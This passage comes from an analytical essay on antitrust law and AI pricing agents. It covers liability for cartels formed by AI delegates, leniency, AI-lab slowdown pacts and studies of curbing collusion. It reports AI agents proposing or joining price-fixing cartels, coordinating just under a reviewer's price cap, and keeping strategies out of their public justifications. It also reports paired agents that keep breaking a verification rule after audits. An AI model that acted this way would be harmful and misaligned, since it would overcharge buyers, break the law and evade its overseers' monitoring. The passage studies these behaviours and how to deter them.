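An AI delegate reads every message as soon as it arrives, but the firm's managers may read none, so *Eturas* raises the awkward question of whether the firm knows what its delegate has read. Suppose A's delegate proposes a price of 60 and B's delegate accepts, though neither firm had asked for a cartel or heard of this one. This happened in the vending-machine games, except that there was no one behind the machines to sue. Oruc says he is not really sure how anyone would contain, monitor or police such collusion. There seems to be no leading decision on such a case yet.

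If the delegates were employees, American law would generally hold a firm liable for what they did within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the firm's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favor suppliers who contributed to an association that promoted the city. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier who had not paid, although his managers had told him to take no part in the boycott. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction. By this standard, a prompt that told the delegate never to fix prices would not be a complete defense. Oruc is more optimistic about compliance programs and thinks trying to prevent violations is "good enough in most cases", even if the attempt fails.

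The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that computer programs, unlike employees, cannot be agents in the legal sense, and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. In one way this makes liability easier to establish. An employee can exceed his authority, but a firm acts through its instruments, so a message from A's delegate is A's message. Contract law already works like this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person was aware of its terms.

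It would be odd if A and B could enforce a contract their delegates made to buy steel but disown one the same delegates made to fix steel prices. Still, section 1 requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and an instrument has no consciousness that a court could attribute to its owner. The firms' lawyers would argue that nobody at either company committed to anything. A court could respond by judging commitment from outward conduct, as courts do in contract law. The delegates' messages would then be better evidence than plaintiffs in cartel cases usually get.

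That argument should work better in a civil suit than in a prosecution, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that a criminal antitrust offense requires intent. A manager who neither knew of the pact nor expected one would have a good defense, and prosecutors would struggle to establish whose intent counted as the firm's. Most likely, A and B would have to compensate the buyers, but nobody would be guilty of a crime.

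In Europe, the firms would find it harder to avoid liability for what their delegates do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a pricing algorithm is treated like an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control, so the firm is liable for its conduct. If a vendor ran the delegate and the firm had no control over it, the closest precedent would be *VM Remonts* (2016). In that case, a consultant helping one firm bid to supply food to Latvian schools used that firm's prices as a reference when preparing two rivals' bids. The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent provider's conduct in three situations: it controlled the provider, it knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or it could reasonably have foreseen the provider's conduct and accepted the risk.

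Published tests make it harder to claim that such conduct was unforeseeable. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, so a firm that gave that model a mailbox and told it to maximize a bank balance would have trouble claiming that it did not expect the resulting pact.

A rule that excused ignorance would also reward firms for staying ignorant. Suppose A could check its delegate's messages at a small cost. If A is liable only for pacts it knows about, checking exposes it to liability and may end a pact that brings in an extra 200 a day. If A is liable either way, checking is usually worth the cost. The case for attributing the delegate's acts to the principal is therefore strong even if the principal did nothing else wrong, because only the principal can read the messages, change the instructions or switch the delegate off.

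Some exchanges would remain hard to classify. In one, Claude Fable 5 refused an invitation to form a cartel while privately planning to match the other seller's prices. Under American law, this would probably count as a rejected invitation followed by lawful matching. The firm that sent the invitation might still face liability, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated unaccepted invitations to collude as unfair methods of competition. In Europe, the refusal might count as distancing the refusing firm from the proposal, though that firm's position would be weaker if its delegate then adopted the exact price in the invitation.

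### High prices without messages

If the delegates reach 60 only by watching each other's prices, current law offers the buyers very little protection. A and B have only made parallel choices, so neither is liable under section 1 or Article 101. It also doesn't seem to matter that both firms chose delegates known to answer price cuts with price cuts. *Gibson* allows competitors to knowingly adopt the same software, so they can presumably knowingly adopt similar strategies too, as long as neither promises the other anything.

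However, competitors can also communicate through prices. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares to travel agents' computers. It alleged that the airlines had used the system to negotiate by announcing fare increases for future dates, withdrawing them if rivals did not follow, and attaching codes that linked one route to another. The airlines settled. Two AI delegates that changed prices thousands of times a day could exchange many more messages this way. A court would have to decide whether a price that no customer had time to pay was an offer to customers or a message to the competitor.

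"Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents" (2018), by the economist Joseph Harrington, proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whether or not the firms communicated. Harrington defines collusion as sellers' use of strategies that reward one another for keeping prices high and punish anyone who cuts them. The law targets communication because no one can observe a manager's strategy directly. But an investigator can, at least in principle, inspect a pricing program's strategy by reading the code, or by feeding the program invented price histories and recording how it responds.

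He suggests deciding which algorithms to ban by running learning programs in simulated markets and comparing those that end up with high prices to those that end up competing. Researchers would look for properties that only the high-price programs have. They would then ban programs with those properties from the simulation and check whether prices fell, and whether the ban also blocked useful behavior, such as raising prices when demand is high. A firm that used a banned program would be liable for its own conduct, so plaintiffs would not need to prove an agreement among the competing firms. In the United States this would probably require a new statute, since section 1 does not cover a firm that acts alone.

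Harrington's rule answers part of Turner's objection because it wouldn't set A's price. It would only ban A's delegate from responding to B in certain ways. But those responses are hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. If B cuts its price to 40, A's best reply is 40, whether A wants to punish B or keep its own customers. A ban on answering price cuts would protect B from competition. The suspicious part of A's strategy is that it charges 60 for as long as B does.

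When sellers can choose any price, the size of a response may help identify punishment. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was clearly larger than one a seller interested only in its current profit would make. But that benchmark depends on costs and demand, so a regulator would need to know a good deal about the market, as under Kaplow's approach.

A ban on punishment would also miss sellers that keep prices high out of habit, like the language models that Tran and Yu trained against a tit-for-tat rival. An inspector would find no reward or punishment in their behavior. A rule that covered these sellers would have to prohibit the high price itself, which would bring back the regulation by judges that Turner wanted to avoid.

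Harrington was writing mainly about programs that learn a pricing rule and then apply it. A delegate built on a language model has no such rule written down. The pricing experiments showed that its behavior depends on its prompt, its notes and its rivals, so the same delegate might pass inspection in one market and fail in another. An inspector could test it against various rivals and prompts, but the firm could rewrite the prompt the next day. The legal rule would have to cover the prompt as well as the model, and the firm would have to keep a record of both.

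## Penalties, leniency and the outsiders antitrust law leaves unprotected

A ban on price-fixing deters the two sellers only if the fine they expect outweighs what they gain from their pact. The pact raises each seller's profit from 600 to 800. Suppose the authorities find one cartel in ten and fine its members, but let them keep their profits. A fine of 1,500 then costs each seller 150 on average, which is less than the 200 it gains. The fine must exceed 2,000 to make the pact unprofitable, or 4,000 if the authorities find only one cartel in twenty.

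This reasoning comes from the theory of optimal deterrence, which assumes that firms weigh the size and likelihood of a penalty against the profit from breaking the law. Stucke's *Morality and Antitrust* describes how the theory helped turn price-fixing in the United States from a misdemeanor into a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. Writing in 2006, Stucke found no clear evidence that penalties had become high enough. This is hard to judge, partly because nobody can count the cartels that escape notice. The economists Bryant and Eckard estimated in 1991 that an American cartel had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of getting caught in a given year, but they could study only cartels that had been caught.

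An AI delegate told to maximize expected profit comes closer than most managers to the rational offender assumed in deterrence theory. It would take the fine into account, but would have no reason to consider the prison time its firm's managers might serve unless told to.

### Confessing first

Many authorities offer leniency, which usually means that the first cartel member to report the cartel pays no fine. Suppose the fine is 1,500 and the chance of detection is still 10 percent. Once A and B have formed their pact, each can report it or stay silent.

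| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 650 each | A −700, B 800 |
| A reports | A 800, B −700 | 50 each |

If both stay silent, each expects 800 minus a tenth of 1,500, or 650. If only one reports, it keeps its 800, while the other seller pays the full 1,500 fine and ends up at −700. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 800 minus half of 1,500, or 50.

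A and B each do better by reporting, whatever the other does, so the law has put them in a second prisoner's dilemma, very close to the original story of the two suspects. Two straightforward maximizers foresee that both will report and that each would earn more by competing, which brings in 600, so they do not form the cartel. Leniency also allows a smaller fine to deter them. Any fine above 400 leaves each seller with less than 600 when both report, whereas without leniency the fine had to exceed 2,000.

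Two constrained maximizers who recognize each other will stay silent, just as they would keep any agreement that benefits them both. Each expects 650, so they form the cartel. Leniency makes no difference to them, and only a fine above 2,000 would stop them. A fine between 400 and 2,000 therefore deters sellers who distrust each other but not those with the disposition Gauthier recommends.

But leniency makes trusting the wrong partner much more expensive. A straightforward seller that fools a constrained one can now charge 40, earn 1,200 and also report the pact, while its victim earns nothing and pays 1,500. Two constrained sellers who recognize each other gain only 50 each from the pact. If half of all sellers are constrained, constraint used to be profitable when mutual recognition was more than six times as likely as exploitation, but now it must be more than 54 times as likely. If constrained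 sellers recognize each other nine times out of ten, the chance of exploitation must therefore be below 2 percent. Human executives would struggle to achieve that, but delegates that can inspect each other's code might manage it.

The example assumes that the sellers make this choice only once. If they face it every day, patience can take the place of trust. A seller that undercuts its partner and reports the pact gets 1,200 today and 600 on every later day, whereas silence is worth 650 a day. Silence pays if

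650 ≥ 1,200(1 − δ) + 600δ,

or δ ≥ 11/12, compared with 2/3 where there is no law against cartels. Sellers that set prices daily would still meet this condition easily. However, the calculation treats each day's fine as separate and lets a discovered cartel start again the next morning. In practice, fines usually reflect how long the cartel has lasted, so a seller has more to gain from reporting first as the cartel gets older.

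The example also leaves out damages. In the United States, buyers who win a price-fixing case get three times what they were overcharged. The pact overcharges them by 20 on each of 40 units, so each seller's share of the tripled damages is 1,200. Since 2004, a firm that receives leniency and cooperates with the buyers can limit its damages to the actual overcharge on its own sales, which is 400 here. A lone reporter would then keep 400, while silence would be worth 800 − 0.1 × (1,500 + 1,200) = 530. Both figures are below 600, so the damages deter the pact. But they also make silence the better choice for a seller that has already joined, as long as it expects its partner to stay silent too.

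### Evidence on leniency

The Justice Department started a leniency program in 1978, but firms rarely used it until 1993, when the department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. More confessions do not necessarily mean fewer cartels, since the firms that confess might belong to cartels that were about to collapse anyway.

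In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller tested whether leniency both exposes and deters cartels. If it does, discoveries should jump when the program begins and later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. American cases from the two decades around 1993 fit that pattern. Miller's model estimates that leniency cut the rate at which cartels form by 59 percent and raised the rate of detection by 62 percent. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions about undetected cartels. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European program of 1996 found that the program brought in more information and shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear sign that it deterred cartels.

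Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had people play sellers who could form cartels and report them. With leniency, a high fine deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of finding one on their own. The researchers concluded that people stayed out mainly because they feared their partners would report them, which is the effect leniency should have on sellers who distrust each other.

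The results were less encouraging for buyers in an earlier experiment by the same group, where leniency reduced the number of cartels but the ones that still formed were more stable. One reason could be that members can punish a cheat by reporting the cartel to the authorities. If B undercuts A for a profit of 1,200 and A then reports the pact, B pays a fine of 1,500 and loses 300 overall. Prices fell substantially only when the experimenters paid a reward to whoever reported the cartel.

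### Whose agreement the law enforces

The ten trades in the earlier example would all gain from a general ban on price-fixing, but each would have reason to break it if the others would not notice. Fines give each trade a reason to comply, so antitrust law can be seen as the enforcement that a universal agreement lacks, though it could also rest on other grounds that happen to support much the same ban.

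Since the 1970s, American economists and judges have emphasized total welfare more than any other ground for antitrust law. Stucke quotes the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp as saying that antitrust "has no moral content and is unconcerned about the distribution of wealth". But judges condemn even price pacts and bidding rings that waste nothing, so they do not apply this standard case by case. A defender of total welfare can reply that simple rules prevent more waste than they cause.

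Consumers' rights explain antitrust law imperfectly. A single monopolist may lawfully charge 60, so buyers have no general right to a competitive price. The law also protects sellers from collusion among buyers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), Californian farmers complained that refiners had agreed on what they would pay for sugar beets, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act protected the farmers. A universal agreement explains that result more easily, since most people sell something and would want protection as both buyers and sellers. But the parties would also want protection from high prices that sellers reach without communicating, which antitrust law does not provide.

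None of these grounds settles whether a price-fixer deserves prison. According to Stucke, people agree that theft and fraud are immoral but have no consensus about antitrust offenses, even as the criminal penalties have grown. He suspects that guilt and shame could deter cartels more cheaply than raising fines further. Gauthier's theory could partly explain why price-fixing deserves blame. When other trades obey a ban on it, a seller that fixes prices benefits from their restraint without returning it, and people who have kept their side of an agreement have reason to resent that.

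Some libertarians deny that price-fixing is wrong. Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that a cartel is a voluntary pooling of property, much like a corporation. In his view, sellers may ask any price for their own goods, and buyers may refuse to pay it. He also held that on a free market nobody can identify a competitive price apart from the price people actually pay, so there is no standard for judging a cartel's price too high. He expected most cartels to fall apart anyway, because members cheat or new firms enter.

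Elzinga (1998), in *Are Antitrust Laws Immoral?*, replies to a libertarian critic that cartels deceive their customers. Each firm presents itself as an independent competitor while hiding that it has agreed on a floor price or that its losing bid is a sham. This is a good objection to secret cartels. It would not apply to two sellers who announced their pact on their websites, even though their buyers would lose the same 1,000.

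Elzinga also doubts that a buyer chooses freely when she must pay the cartel's price or go without, and he compares her to someone a robber forces to choose between her money and her life. The comparison holds only if the buyer already had a claim to a better offer, and the same difficulty weakened her complaint under Gauthier's proviso.

His most practical argument is that without cartel law, angry buyers would ask politicians to regulate prices directly, which would restrict sellers' freedom more. He therefore describes the ban as "a rejection of laissez-faire in the interests of laissez-faire". A libertarian could answer with a milder policy, under which courts would allow price pacts but refuse to enforce them, as English and American courts often did before 1890. That policy relies on sellers being tempted to break pacts when they would owe their partners nothing for doing so. It would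 therefore protect buyers from straightforward maximizers much better than from delegates that can commit themselves without a court. Even among human firms, cheating is an unreliable safeguard. The economists Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of cartels in 2006 and found that many broke up within a year, but that the average lasted about five.

### Buyers with no claim

Even where cartel law applies, it leaves out some of the people a cartel harms. People who would have bought at a price of 40 but not at 60 usually can't recover anything, since they never paid an overcharge. In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the Supreme Court largely limited federal damages to those who bought directly from the cartel. A shop that did so can sue even if it passed on the whole increase, but its customers have to rely on state law, which only some states have changed to allow their claims.

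Foreign buyers can have even less protection. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American firms form associations to fix export prices, as long as they register with the Federal Trade Commission and do not restrain trade inside the United States or American competitors' exports. Congress wanted to help small exporters stand up to foreign cartels, but the exemption also covers large firms and sales to customers who are not organized.

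Suppose A and B are American and all their profits stay in the United States. If every buyer lives abroad, the pact brings the country 400 and costs foreigners 1,000. If a share x of the buyers live in the United States, the country gains 400 − 1,000x, so it benefits as long as fewer than 40 percent of the buyers live there. A government that cares only about its residents would therefore ban cartels that sell at home and permit many that sell abroad. If two similar countries both do this, each gains 400 from its own exporters' cartel and loses 1,000 to the other's. The governments then face the same dilemma as the ten trades, and no international authority can fine them.

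The importing country can still enforce its own competition law. American soda ash producers sold abroad through a Webb-Pomerene association for decades. South Africa's competition authority prosecuted the association, which admitted to price-fixing in 2008 and paid a fine. A country without an effective competition authority has no such remedy.

In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), foreign companies sued in American courts over vitamins they had bought outside the United States from a worldwide cartel whose members included Roche and BASF. A 1982 statute keeps most foreign commerce outside the Sherman Act unless the conduct directly and substantially affects American commerce and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim. The Supreme Court held that foreign buyers cannot sue if their loss is independent of the harm in the United States.

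The companies then argued that the two were connected, because vitamins are easy to ship and the cartel could not have kept prices high elsewhere if they had been low in the United States. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2005 because it found the connection too indirect. The argument still makes good economic sense, and it shows why national penalties may be too low. Suppose A and B must fix prices in both of two countries or in neither, each seller gains 200 in each country, and only one country fines cartels. With a 10 percent chance of detection, that country's fine on each seller has to exceed 4,000 to deter the pact, twice what would be needed if the sellers gained only from its own buyers. Stucke lists the need for a global fine to deter global harm among the problems of optimal deterrence.

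The Court had a serious reason for its ruling, however. Several governments, including those of Germany, Canada and Japan, had warned that damages awarded in American courts could undermine their own enforcement. A firm that confessed to a cartel in Germany might have to pay buyers worldwide three times their losses in the United States, so it would probably keep quiet. Shutting foreign buyers out of American courts may therefore help expose the cartels that harm them, if their own countries have effective leniency programs.

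### Workers who fix their wages

In economic terms, a union whose members refuse to work below an agreed wage is a cartel of sellers. American courts used the Sherman Act against unions until Congress exempted them, first in the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and then more effectively in 1932.

The best economic argument for the exemption is that employers often have power over wages. Suppose a town has one employer, each worker adds 100 to its revenue, and it must pay every worker a wage of L to attract L workers. The employer earns L(100 − L), which is highest when it hires 50 workers at a wage of 50. If a union holds the wage at 70, the employer hires 70 workers, because hiring fewer no longer lowers the wage. Its profit falls from 2,500 to 2,100, while the workers' surplus rises from 1,250 to 2,450. Unlike the sellers'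 pact, the union's agreement increases both output and total surplus.

Where many employers already compete for workers, the same tactic can reduce employment and raise prices, but the exemption applies in both cases. It does not cover some agreements between unions and employers. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a union of electrical workers in New York had joined with local contractors and manufacturers to shut out equipment from elsewhere. Wages and equipment prices in the city rose. The Supreme Court held that the union lost its protection by helping businesses control the market.

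It is unclear whether the labor exemption from antitrust law covers self-employed workers, so it might not protect drivers or freelancers whose AI delegates agreed on a minimum fee. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement interpreting the exemption in light of the need to protect workers' organizing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that an agency's interpretation cannot create a new exemption, and that attempts to broaden exemptions predictably lead to disputes about their effects on people who take no part. The article discusses this because AI companies had also begun asking for an exemption.

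### Agreements to slow AI development

Competing AI companies might agree to develop their most powerful systems more slowly. This would restrict competition, but it could help outsiders, who would be among the victims if a dangerous system escaped control or malicious people obtained it. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that people who are not parties to any transaction bear much of this risk.

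Suppose two developers face the same payoffs as the two sellers, so each earns 800 if both go slowly and 600 if they race. A slowdown costs subscribers 1,000, because better products reach them later, and the reduced risk is worth G in total to everyone. Since the developers together gain 400, the slowdown does more good than harm only if G is greater than 600. They gain that 400 even if G is zero, so their enthusiasm for a slowdown is very weak evidence that it would make anyone else safer.

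Courts may never make that comparison. Felstead explains that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn per se, without weighing its benefits. Even if a court did weigh them, safety might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

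Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. If each company decides separately whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but so is the likely effect, since each can gain by continuing. A formal agreement is more likely to hold but also more likely to be illegal. The commitments, checks and penalties that would keep developers from cheating would also help a plaintiff prove that they agreed. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

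On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), called for limits on the rate of AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that four users sued the companies less than a week later, arguing that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' public messages were an acceptance. Posner described price increases among a few sellers in similar terms. But a rival who posts that Amodei is right has not clearly promised to slow down, so the users will probably need evidence of a more definite commitment.

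The users say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), though they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The same month, four nonprofit groups made the opposite demand in a California state court. They asked for an order barring five companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The plaintiffs in both suits say they are protecting people outside the companies' bargain, so we can't use outsiders' interests to decide between the suits without some estimate of G.

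The companies' request for an exemption drew suspicion. Legal 500 describes Amodei's version as limited to conversations about safety, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. According to Mondaq, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden young companies much more than established ones. If that is right, would-be competitors are also outsiders, and the comparison should include their loss.

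By November, the debate was mostly about whether companies needed official guidance. The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, perhaps letters stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of comments, so they don't show what antitrust lawyers generally think.

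Guidance would be most useful for cooperation that leaves each company free to set its own pace. Mondaq describes a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could exchange reports of dangerous model behavior on similar terms. An agreement about release dates or the speed of development is much closer to restricting output, and guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over it. Existing statutes protect such agreements only partly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

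Legislation would avoid the problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, though he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. A legislature can weigh the subscribers' loss against the public's safety. Developers have little incentive to do this, and the engineers' case may prevent a court from doing it. But American legislators answer to American voters, and people in other countries face many of the same risks.

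## AI agents instructed or built to refuse collusion

Antitrust law threatens the principal with penalties and leaves it to decide how its delegate should behave. Another approach is to give the delegate itself a duty to outsiders. A firm can instruct the delegate in its prompt not to collude, or have a person or another program review each price before it takes effect. A developer can also train the delegate to obey the law even when its principal would rather it didn't. The instruction is the cheapest of these, but the firm can delete it at any time.

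### Telling a delegate not to collude

Keppo and colleagues told sellers running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. They ran each combination of sellers five times in a market where the competitive price was 1.47.

| Sellers | Average price without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Two myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
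| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

These sellers could not exchange messages, so the instruction worked against tacit collusion, which the law mostly permits. But it left the sellers with far less profit than competition would have. Under the experiment's demand formula, each of two sellers earns about 0.24 per period at a price of 2.31, 0.22 at the competitive price, and 0.02 at 1.04. If its rival stayed at 1.04, a seller could more than triple its profit by charging 1.33, which would not be collusion. Perhaps the agents treated any price much above cost as suspect. Or perhaps the instruction only removed their reason for restraint and left GPT-5-mini's tendency to undercut, since the myopic sellers already priced close to cost without the instruction.

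Buyers would benefit from such prices, but a firm with rent and wages to pay could not survive on them and would soon delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues warn that firms may have no incentive to write such an instruction, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

Warning agents that someone is monitoring the market seems to reduce collusion less than prohibiting it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the prompt that had produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Over seven runs, the warning lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six runs still ended above the competitive price.

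The same study then tried a penalty without a warning. It deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, and the deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw only the reduced profit. Their average price fell to 1.51, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Seven runs with one model are thin evidence, but a firm could apply the same method by deducting expected damages from the profit figures it shows its delegate. The delegate would then avoid overcharging without having to understand antitrust law.

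### Reviewing each price

A reviewer can block an agent's price even if the agent ignores its instructions. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of review in a repeated market with two sellers: logging, which only recorded the agents' actions; revision, which gave an agent one chance to change its price; and a veto. They estimate that a veto lowered their index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 and revision lowered it by 0.46.

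But the best method depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it, and GPT-5.4 mini's stayed above it under all three methods. Anto and Vazquez attribute the difference to how each model responded to the reviewer's price cap in its notes. DeepSeek's notes treated the cap as a target to beat, GPT-5.4 mini set its price just under the cap, and Claude's notes described the lower price as its own discovery.

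A delegate that prices just under the cap profits when the reviewer sets the cap too high. Suppose a reviewer allows our two sellers to charge up to 44 because it cannot be sure that the competitive price is 40. If both delegates settle at 44, buyers purchase 56 units. Each seller earns 672 instead of 600, and the buyers' surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,568. Buyers still do much better than at a price of 60, but the reviewer has given the sellers a price to coordinate on.

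Reading the delegate's explanations does not reliably solve this problem. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured flag for disclosing their own conduct. Sometimes the agents recorded a strategy in their notes but kept it out of their public justifications, and sometimes it appeared in neither. The flag was the clearest of the three, though none was reliable for every model.

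### Delegates that have already colluded

A firm may discover that its delegate has been colluding and only then tell it to stop. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied what happens next, using a work-checking task rather than a market. Two agents checked each other's work and were told to accept it only after seeing a complete record, which was too long to send. Accepting anyway usually earned a reward. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work in breach of the rule, Cahyono saved the pair's history and restarted the pair from there with one thing changed. The study used 45 histories from three models, in 1,325 runs.

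Telling the agents that the reward had ended often made little difference. They still accepted each other's work in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When an audit message named the violation and came with a penalty, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell from 83 to 19 percent, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80 percent.

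When Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair after the reward had ended, the new agent never broke the rule, though its partner often still did. If the reward continued, the new agent usually learned to break the rule too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs that kept one of the old agents, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Erasing both agents' memories after the reward had ended stopped the collusion in every case.

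How much of this applies to prices is uncertain. The agents could satisfy the rule only by rejecting everything, even though accepting the work was often right. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete records, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted. He also tried two market settings, but new agents had no competitive habit to return to, so he could not tell whether collusion had persisted. A seller that erases its delegate's memory might therefore get a delegate that raises prices again. In any case, A can erase only its own delegate's memory, and B's delegate would remember the old price.

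### Obeying the law against the principal's wishes

An agent trained to refuse collusion would have that disposition from the beginning. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves the principal. A henchman still weighs the consequences of breaking the law, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because being stopped would be worse than arriving late.

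The contrast comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. H. L. A. Hart described people who take an internal point of view, accepting a rule as a guide to conduct. *Law-Following AI* argues that a developer can design an AI agent to behave as if it accepted a rule, whether or not it can accept anything. In Gauthier's terms, a henchman is a straightforward maximizer working for its principal. A law-following delegate is not quite a constrained maximizer, because it follows the rule even when dealing with people who do not.

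The law already treats human agents this way. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful order, and the order does not excuse her if she does. But the freedom to refuse protects outsiders partly because employees have consciences and fear prison. An AI henchman has neither, and *Law-Following AI* adds that it would be less likely to inform on its principal in return for a lighter sentence.

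For price-fixing, the rule could be fairly simple. The article suggests judging an agent by its outward conduct when its mental state is in doubt. A delegate could pass such a test by never proposing a price to a competitor or accepting one from it. In harder cases, it might predict how an honest court with access to the evidence would rule. It might then accept a shared pricing program in Las Vegas but refuse one in Atlantic City.

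The article makes its strongest case for applying the duty to AI agents that exercise government power, and it leaves open when private firms should have to use law-following agents. It places central parts of the criminal law high on the list of laws to follow. These would presumably include the ban on price-fixing in the United States, where price-fixing is a felony. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* (2026) do not claim that the group reached a consensus.

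Developers were already trying something similar when the article appeared. OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's training principles discouraged illegal activity. *Law-Following AI* says it is unclear how well this works. The vending-machine games are not encouraging, since some agents tried price-fixing even though they knew it was probably illegal.

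### What a self-interested principal would choose

Suppose A can buy either a henchman or a law-following delegate, and B's delegate is willing to fix the price. The henchman would join the pact and earn A 800, while the law-following delegate would refuse and earn A 600. If B's delegate would have charged 40 anyway, A loses nothing by refusing. The buyers gain 1,000 from A's refusal even if B remains willing to collude, because B cannot hold the price at 60 alone. *Law-Following AI* accepts that legal constraints are "a tax on the principal's goals" and expects healthy demand for henchmen wherever they are sold.

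A penalty reduces the profit from collusion, but it does not by itself give the law-following delegate an advantage, because a henchman that judges the risk correctly earns at least as much and sometimes more. If the fine is too small to deter it, the henchman joins the pact. If the authorities detect one pact in ten and the fine is 3,000, the henchman would expect to earn only 500 from the pact, so it declines and earns 600, the same as the law-following delegate.

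A henchman that misjudges the risk can earn less than a law-following delegate. If the fine stays at 3,000 and the chance of detection is 5 percent in four markets out of five and 30 percent in the fifth, the pact is worth 650 in each of the safer markets and −100 in the risky one. A henchman that can always tell them apart averages 640. If it mistakes one kind of market for the other with probability e, it averages 640 − 180e. The law-following delegate earns 600 everywhere, so it is the better choice if the henchman is wrong more than two times in nine. The vending agents proposed price floors by email, which suggests that such agents judge the risk poorly.

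The prospect of winning more buyers could give A a stronger reason to use a delegate that refuses to collude. Suppose an independent tester certifies such delegates, and three quarters of buyers choose a certified seller over an uncertified one at the same price. A and B collude at 60 if neither is certified, but both charge 40 if at least one is.

| | B has no certificate | B has a certificate |
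|---|---|---|
| A has no certificate | 800 each | A 300, B 900 |
| A has a certificate | A 900, B 300 | 600 each |

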